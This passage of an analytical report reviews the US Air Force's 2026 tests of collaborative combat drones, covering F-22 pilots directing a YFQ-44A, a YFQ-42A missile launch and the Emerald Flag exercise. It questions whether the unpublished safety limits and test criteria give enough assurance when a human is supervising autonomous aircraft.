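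An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in early October. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot gave the aircraft broad tactical instructions, and its onboard software worked out how to follow them as it performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for the new ones (FlightGlobal, *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*). The October 2026 test used an aircraft that the Air Force is buying. It was an advance in controlling the drones, but public accounts do not give the distance between the two jets, the limits for stopping the test, or any criteria for passing it.

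Directing a drone is also different from being its safety pilot. On the X-62A, a person on board can take the controls directly. An F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to fly the aircraft while watching the drone. Suppose the drone starts closing on the F-22 at 60 knots. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice and two more to send an instruction, and the drone takes another second to respond, the gap will shrink by about 500 feet before the drone reacts. Either the limit for stopping the test has to allow for that delay, someone else must be ready to take over, or the drone needs automatic protection against coming too close.

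The mission software could also change. In late September Helfrich, by then a brigadier general, said the Air Force was close to choosing a supplier, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones in the coming* (2026). Two suppliers' agents could respond differently to the same instruction beside the same F-22, so good results with one would be weak evidence about the other. The Air Force would therefore need to repeat the tests near crewed aircraft with whichever software it chose.

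In November, General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). Releasing a missile of roughly 350 pounds immediately changes an aircraft's weight and can shift its balance, so the shot is relevant to the kind of calculation that failed in April. However, General Atomics announced it as a weapons test, and one successful shot cannot show that the autopilot handles every load correctly.

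In early December, two drones of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. The Air Force would have needed various clearances because the FAA restricts where uncrewed aircraft can fly (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Trevithick and Altman assume that crewed chase aircraft went along, but the Air Force declined to give details.

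Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said in September that the exercise would be the first to combine the drones with older and newer crewed fighters in a simulated attack on enemy air forces. He described the drones' role as small, and wanted to find out whether the radios and targeting controls worked and to help pilots learn to trust the drones. Starting small makes sense because a fault in how two drones share a task may appear only when both are flying, as it did in TACE's simulated search.

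The Air Force has not published the conditions a drone must meet before joining such an exercise, how far it must stay from crewed jets, or how well it must perform before moving to the next stage. It may well have such rules and keep them secret, since they could reveal tactics. But outsiders cannot tell whether a drone that completed the exercise passed a demanding test or simply flew without an accident.

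Coverage of the tests up to 3 December includes no report of a second crash. This is encouraging evidence that no more aircraft were lost, but much weaker evidence that there were no other safety-of-flight failures. A crash is hard to keep out of the news, but if a drone flew 500 feet closer to an F-22 than planned, the public would probably hear of it only if the Air Force chose to report it.
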